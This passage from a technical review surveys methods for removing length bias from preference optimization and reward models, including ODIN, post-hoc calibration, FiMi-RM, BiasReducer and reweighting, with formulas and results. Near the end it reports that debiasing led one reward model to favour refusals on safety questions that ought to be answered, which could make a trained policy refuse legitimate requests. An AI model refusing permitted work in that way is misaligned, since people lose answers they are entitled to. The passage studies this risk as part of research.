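| R-DPO | – | 8 of 12 |
| SimPO | 4 of 4 | 4 of 8 |
| SamPO | 2 of 2 | 6 of 6 |
| LD-DPO | 6 of 6 | – |

SamPO is the only method that beat DPO in every test by another group, but by just 0.6 to 2.1 points and with answers only 1% to 15% shorter. R-DPO controlled length better, bringing answers back to roughly the SFT model's length in all six cases in the LD-DPO paper. In the SimPO paper, R-DPO's raw win rates stayed within about a point of DPO's. LD-DPO looks best on both performance and length control, but only in its developers' own tests.

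The LD-DPO paper reports win rates uncorrected for length only on Arena-Hard. There, LD-DPO and DPO had about the same win rate for both Llama chat models, and LD-DPO's answers were 9% and 13% shorter. For the Qwen2 chat model, LD-DPO's win rate was 31.2%, compared with 23.4% for DPO.

Studies disagree on how much SimPO lowers mathematics accuracy. Meng and colleagues found that accuracy fell in all four of their models, with an 18-point drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Lu and colleagues tested a SimPO version of that model released by Meng's group, and it scored 72.9, two points below the model before SimPO. Much of the apparent loss may therefore come from how the test presented the questions, which Meng and colleagues also suggest as a possible cause. But when Lu and colleagues used SimPO on Tulu 2, mathematics accuracy fell from 40.6 to 29.6, and the length-controlled win rate dropped below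 the SFT model's.

In the LD-DPO paper, every method's average over eight benchmarks with checkable answers stayed within about 1.2 points of the SFT model's. LD-DPO beat DPO in all six cases, by less than a point. Controlling length did not reduce accuracy on these tasks, but DPO had not improved it much.

These results come mostly from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that are now several generations old, so they are weak evidence of how the methods would rank on current models. The methods have stayed in use longer than those models. *MDPO* (2025), a method for mathematical reasoning, builds on SimPO and calls it one of the most popular methods.

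The gains that remain after length control are therefore mainly gains in GPT-4's ratings of the answers. The exceptions are SamPO's human evaluation and SimPO's Chatbot Arena result. Some of the remaining gain may also come from heavier formatting, which offline DPO can produce and length control does not correct for.

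## Training and editing reward models to ignore length

Developers who train a separate reward model can correct the reward before any policy learns from it. They can give the model a separate output for length, subtract the effect of length from its scores, change the comparisons it learns from, or edit its weights after training. Most of these methods assume that longer answers are, on average, no better than shorter ones.

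### A separate output for length

A standard reward model ends in a linear layer, or head, that turns its internal representation of an answer into one number. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues gave the model two heads, one for quality ($r^Q$) and one for length ($r^L$). As in the two-output method that Zhang and colleagues used against format bias, the sum of the two scores has to predict the rater's choice. Two further losses separate the heads:

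$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{length}} = \left|\rho(r^Q, \ell)\right| - \rho(r^L, \ell), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orth}} = \left|W_Q W_L^{\top}\right|$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $\rho$ is the correlation across a batch, and $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are the weights of the two heads. The length loss is the same as in the format method, but with token count in place of formatting features, and it targets only the linear relation between quality score and length. The orthogonality loss is zero when $W_Q$ and $W_L$ are perpendicular. A quality head with all its weights at zero would avoid both penalties, so the researchers normalize the weights to prevent this. After training, they discard the length head and use only $r^Q$ to reward the policy.

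The researchers trained ODIN on 22,065 human comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. ODIN's quality score had a correlation of −0.03 with length, and its accuracy on held-out pairs was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for a standard reward model. That loss is small, given that the longer answer was preferred in 66% of those pairs.

However, removing the correlation did not stop ODIN from favoring longer answers. Its accuracy was only 45.4%, up from the standard model's 39.3%, when raters had preferred the shorter answer, and fell from 86.8% to 82.4% when they had preferred the longer one. These figures imply that ODIN scored the longer answer higher in about 73% of the test pairs, compared with 78% for the standard model, while raters preferred the longer answer in 66%. One possible reason is that the correlation is measured across answers to many different prompts, while each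 test pair contains two answers to the same prompt.

### Subtracting the effect of length from the score

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, leave the reward model as it is and correct its scores afterwards. They assume that each score is the sum of a true reward and a bonus that depends only on length. To estimate the bonus, they take a large set of scored answers and fit a smooth curve $\hat r(\ell)$ that predicts reward from length alone. The corrected gap between two answers is

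$$\hat\Delta = \big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big) - \big(\hat r(\ell_1) - \hat r(\ell_2)\big)$$

Suppose a long answer scores 2.0 and a short one 1.5. If answers of those lengths typically score 1.8 and 1.0, length alone predicts a gap of 0.8. Subtracting this from the actual gap of 0.5 gives a corrected gap of −0.3, so the short answer ranks higher.

A simpler version averages the rewards of answers within a fixed distance of each length. The main version is a locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length and gives more weight to answers closer to that length. It then repeats the fit with less weight on outliers. Calibrating 300,000 scores takes about 30 seconds on one processor.

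Across 33 public reward models, the best version of the regression method raised RewardBench accuracy by 3.11 points on average, with changes for individual models ranging from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 9. A fixed penalty per character raised it by 2.18 points. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.29 to 0.02 with the regression and to 0.21 with the penalty.

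A fixed penalty is hard to set because reward models use different scales. A penalty of 0.001 per character subtracts one point from a 1,000-character answer, which is a large change if scores range from 0 to 2 but a negligible one if they range over thousands. Huang and colleagues measured how much a reward model's evaluations of the same language models changed when those models wrote more or less verbosely. For Eurus-RM-7b, the measure was 37.8% before correction, stayed at 37.8% with the penalty, and fell to 11.8% with the regression.

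The calibration assumes that long and short answers have equal true rewards on average. If longer answers really are better, the curve includes that advantage and the method subtracts it. Huang and colleagues also offer a version that subtracts only part of the curve, but someone has to choose how much. Ferrara and colleagues showed that this normative decision can't be made from the votes alone.

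Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also fit a curve, but they use it to retrain the reward model. Their method, FiMi-RM, starts with an ordinary reward model that has learned to favor length. A small neural network $f$, which receives only the answer's length, then learns to predict that model's scores. Finally, the two take turns training, switching every eight steps, with these losses:

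$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fit}} = -\left|\rho\big(r, f(\ell)\big)\right|, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{debias}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \left|\rho\big(r, f(\ell)\big)\right|$$

The small network is trained to predict the reward from length, and the reward model is trained to make that impossible while the Bradley-Terry loss $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}$ trains it to predict the raters' choices.

$f$ can be a curve, which is an advantage over ODIN because a reward model can depend heavily on length without being linearly correlated with it. This happens, for example, if it scores medium-length answers highest and short and long ones equally low. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and sometimes fell slightly. They also found that ODIN mainly shifted the selected answers toward medium lengths, while FiMi-RM selected more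 short ones.

They trained each type of reward model on 30,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table shows accuracy on held-out pairs, both overall and split by which answer the raters preferred.

| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
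| | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Standard | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

FiMi-RM came closest to equal accuracy on the two kinds of pairs, and its overall accuracy barely changed. With Qwen, it scored the longer answer higher in about 57% of pairs, close to the raters' 58%, while the standard model did so in about 65%. Zhao and colleagues argue that accuracy fell on pairs won by the longer answer because the model relied less on length as a shortcut, not because it became worse at judging answers. The steady overall accuracy supports this, although they acknowledge that people may have good reasons to prefer more detailed answers.

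### Changing the comparisons

Training on pairs in which length and content vary separately can teach a reward model to ignore length. Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, used GPT-4o-mini to write two kinds of variants of existing answers. One kind changes the length but keeps the meaning, for example by adding or removing filler. The other keeps the length but makes the content worse, for example by replacing a detail with wrong information.

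Kim and colleagues began with 50,000 pairs in which the longer answer had won. Suppose a reward model prefers a 200-word answer A to a 100-word answer B. GPT-4o-mini rewrites A in 100 words without changing its meaning. If the reward model now prefers B to the shortened A, its original choice probably depended on length. They classified a pair as biased when more than half of such rewrites reversed the choice, which happened in 47% of pairs.

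These biased pairs were used to create about 412,000 new pairs for further training, of two types. In one, B ranks above the shortened A. In the other, an original answer ranks above a version of the same length with worse content.

The labels on the first type are questionable. A was the preferred answer in the original label. B is now labeled better than the shortened A because a small reward model reversed its ranking, and no human judged the new pair. If A originally won because of its content, the new label is wrong, and the method can teach the reward model to reject good content that happened to come in a long answer.

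The accuracy results add to this doubt. On Chatbot Arena votes where people had chosen a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. On RewardBench, the average rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, while accuracy on ordinary chat questions fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. Guessing would score about 50% on each, so the model lost its preference for length without showing much ability to distinguish good answers from bad ones in other ways.

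Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object to treating length as irrelevant. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, they argue that separating quality from length is unreasonable when the user has asked for a particular length. Their response-conditioned version of the Bradley-Terry model trains on preference data with explicit length requests added, such as a 20-word limit on the question about boiling eggs. The model is meant to learn when length matters, and to judge content when it doesn't. They apply the idea to both reward models and DPO, and report less length bias and better compliance with length requests.

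Part of their case is that ordinary reward models pay little attention to the prompt. They trained six on OpenAssistant, the human-labeled dataset that ODIN used, then replaced every test prompt with either the words "empty prompt" or a prompt from another conversation. Accuracy had been between 56% and 64%, and it stayed in about the same range after either change. The models also made the same choice as before in at least 85% of pairs. They may well have been responding to length, since scores rose steadily with it, but general fluency could also explain the result because it doesn't depend on the prompt either. The result helps explain why Singhal and colleagues found it useful to add mismatched pairs, which can be labeled correctly only by reading the prompt.

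Cai and colleagues also found that the longer answer won 59.8% of their test pairs, so always choosing it would have beaten three of their six reward models. They had GPT-4o rewrite every pair twice, once with the winner longer and once with it shorter, while keeping the meaning similar. Most of the ordinary reward models scored no more than 60% on this set. Such a test is more informative than one made only of pairs won by the shorter answer, because a model can't do well on it by always choosing the shorter answer.

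ALBM, a 2025 method by Bu and colleagues, makes the length correction depend on the question even when the user doesn't specify a length. According to Zhao and colleagues, it adds a component that analyzes the prompt and reweights the reward accordingly. This addresses a weakness of the fitted curves, which apply the same adjustment to a yes-or-no question as to a request for an essay.

Developers can also keep the existing pairs and change how much each one counts. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) do this with RM-Bench, a benchmark that presents each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown. The correct answer has the more elaborate style on the Easy split, the wrong answer has it on the Hard split, and both have the same style on the Normal split.

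Wang and colleagues sampled slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and measured how the copies' loss on each training pair varied with their loss on each split. They used this to estimate how to reweight about 74,500 training pairs so that the model would do better on Hard and worse on Easy. They aimed for worse results on Easy because a model that ignores style loses the help that style gives there. They then retrained the model with the new weights, swapping the winner and loser in the 5% of pairs whose weight was negative.

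Accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 points, from 42.4% to 56.6%, while accuracy on Easy fell by 14.0. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, fell by 1.4 points. The method worked almost exactly as intended on chat questions, where accuracy became nearly equal on Easy and Hard, at about 66%, and rose slightly on pairs with matched styles.

It did much worse on safety questions that the model ought to answer, where accuracy on pairs with matched styles fell from 92.2% to 75.4%. The wrong answer to such a question is usually a refusal, which tends to be short, so a reward model that has learned to discount length may start to favor refusals. Wang and colleagues traced much of the damage to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. A second set of weights, with separate targets for each subject, gained 10.2 points on Hard and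 1.7 overall, but lost 4.3 on RewardBench 2. The targets for both sets of weights also came from RM-Bench, so its scores are not an independent test.

### Editing the last layer

BiasReducer, a 2026 method by Liu and colleagues, changes only the final linear layer of a trained reward model. Earlier editing methods removed a direction for one bias that the developer had named in advance. BiasReducer prepares edits for seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy, and chooses among them for each new dataset.

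The reward is $w^{\top}h + b$, where $h$ is the model's internal representation of an answer, $w$ is the weight vector of the last layer and $b$ is a constant. Liu and colleagues first train a small network to detect each feature in $h$. For length, it learns from differences in word count and from answers rewritten to be longer or shorter. They then compute $C$, the covariance between $h$ and the detector's output, and change the weights to

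$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^{\top}C}{C^{\top}C}\,C$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ removes the linear relation between the reward and the detected feature. A smaller value removes only part of it, and a larger value reverses it. Liu and colleagues choose the value that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than two points.

To choose the edits for a new dataset, the method ranks the features by how strongly the scores vary with each one and how much its edit would change the scores. This requires answers and scores, but no preference labels. The stronger version combines up to four edits.

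The table gives average accuracy for five reward models. The retrained models received additional training on pairs designed to reduce bias.

| Benchmark | Original | Retrained | BiasReducer | Gain from BiasReducer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, Hard split | 52.5% | 56.8% | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
| Arena style-conflict set | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

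The largest gain, on the Arena set, is the hardest to interpret. Liu and colleagues built this set from a public release of about 140,000 votes, selecting 1,000 comparisons from English, single-turn conversations without code in which people chose the much shorter answer. A rule that always picks the shorter answer would score 100%, so an edit that made the reward model penalize length would look like a success.

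Some of the edits did go that far. For one reward model, the length edit on this set used $\lambda = 1.5$, which makes the relation between reward and detected length negative and half as strong as it was originally. The Hard split of RM-Bench also contains only pairs in which the more elaborate answer is wrong. The two-point limit on lost accuracy gives some protection against overcorrection, but results on the Easy split would have shown how much the edits reduced accuracy when the longer answer is better.

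### Answers from the trained policies

For a developer, a corrected reward model is useful only if it leads to a better policy. The table compares policies trained on corrected rewards to policies trained the same way on the original rewards. Quality is the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, except for BiasReducer, where Claude Sonnet 5 rated each answer from 1 to 10 with instructions not to reward length or formatting.

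| Correction | Policy and training | Length compared with original reward | Length compared with before training | Quality, original reward | Quality, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, reward model 1 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | −22% | −5% | 41.8% | 51.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, reward model 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO | −24% | −6% | 41.0% | 50.5% |
| Huang and colleagues, reward model 1 | Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO | −24% | +18% | 62.8% | 69.5% |
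| Huang and colleagues, reward model 2 | Gemma-2-9B-it, DPO | −15% | +17% | 63.2% | 70.5% |
| FiMi-RM | Qwen2.5-7B, DPO | −31% | – | 58.6% | 62.2% |
| FiMi-RM | Gemma 2 9B, DPO | −29% | – | 57.4% | 59.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | OpenLLaMA-3B, PPO | −45% | −46% | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| BiasReducer | Qwen3-4B, GRPO | −14% | +4% | 4.29 | 4.53 |
| BiasReducer | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, GRPO | −8% | −3% | 4.02 | 4.01 |

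The win rates are comparable only within a study, because each study used a different baseline model. The corrected reward produced shorter answers in every study. Measured quality rose in every run except the last, where it stayed the same.

Chen and colleagues compared policies at matched lengths, so the results for ODIN don't fit this format. They trained many policies with PPO and with ReMax, a simpler reinforcement-learning method, and plotted GPT-4's ratings against average length. From 210 tokens upward (the SFT model averaged 220), the best ODIN policies scored higher than the best policies with a standard reward model, although the standard runs had received more tuning, including length penalties and caps on the reward.

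Chen and colleagues also ran the only human evaluation of policies in this group. Eight college students compared answers from ODIN policies with answers from policies trained on a standard reward with a length penalty, at three matched lengths. The students preferred ODIN's answers at all three, by a margin that grew with length. The study was small, with 60 prompts per length, but it directly tested whether quality improves when length is held equal.

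ODIN did less well when other researchers tested it. In Zhao and colleagues' DPO runs, it raised the length-controlled win rate by less than a point for both Qwen and Gemma. With best-of-8 sampling, it gained about 3 points for Qwen and half a point for Gemma, while FiMi-RM gained about 4 for each. Kim and colleagues' version of ODIN produced a policy with a win rate of 12.2%, below the SFT model's 17.0%. Their ODIN reward model scored only 49.6% on RewardBench, so the low win rate is probably due more to their small reimplementation than to the method.

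A simple length penalty may be enough in some cases. In Huang and colleagues' four DPO runs, it produced 42% to 85% of the improvement that the fitted curve did. For Gemma, however, the penalty made answers slightly shorter than before training, while the curve produced longer answers that scored higher after adjusting for length. In Zhao and colleagues' DPO runs, a length penalty shortened answers by 6% to 11% and changed the win rate by less than a point. The difference between the studies is consistent with the problem of scale, since a penalty that suits one reward model can be far too weak for another.

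Huang and colleagues also tested their policies on eight benchmarks that don't use GPT-4 as a judge. DPO with the original reward lowered the average score in all four runs, by 1.8 to 8.4 points. The calibrated reward recovered 0.9 to 3.0 of those points. The correction therefore had some benefit beyond raising GPT-4's ratings, although every policy still scored below the model it started from.

BiasReducer's effect on quality is uncertain because each GRPO result is based on 100 test prompts. For Qwen, the quality rating rose by 0.24, while the share of answers that Claude rated unnecessarily wordy fell from 74% to 58%. In best-of-256 sampling, the edited reward model also selected answers about 15% shorter with nearly the same quality rating for both policies. All of these runs used the reward model that had gained most from editing on the Arena set, so they probably show the method at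 its best.

The most surprising result is from Kim and colleagues, whose reward model performed at about chance on RewardBench, yet the policy trained with it nearly doubled its length-controlled win rate. Even the uncorrected win rate rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%, although the answers were little more than half as long. Their ODIN policy wrote equally short answers and did badly, so brevity may not fully explain the gain, though it may help a rambling 3-billion-parameter model. The pairs with deliberately worsened content may have taught the reward model something that RewardBench doesn't measure.

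Most of these gains were still measured by a language model's judgments, and none of the AlpacaEval results show whether the shorter answers contained more bold text or lists. BiasReducer's evaluation at least included an instruction for the judge to ignore both.

Reward-model accuracy also predicts policy quality poorly. FiMi-RM was slightly less accurate than the standard Qwen reward model but led to a better policy, and Kim and colleagues' reward model led to a large improvement despite near-chance accuracy. The results for *Patterning in Practice* are accuracy scores for reward models, so they are limited evidence of how a policy would behave. The 14-point gain on Hard may lead to shorter and better answers, but the loss of accuracy on safety questions could also lead a policy to refuse requests it should answer.
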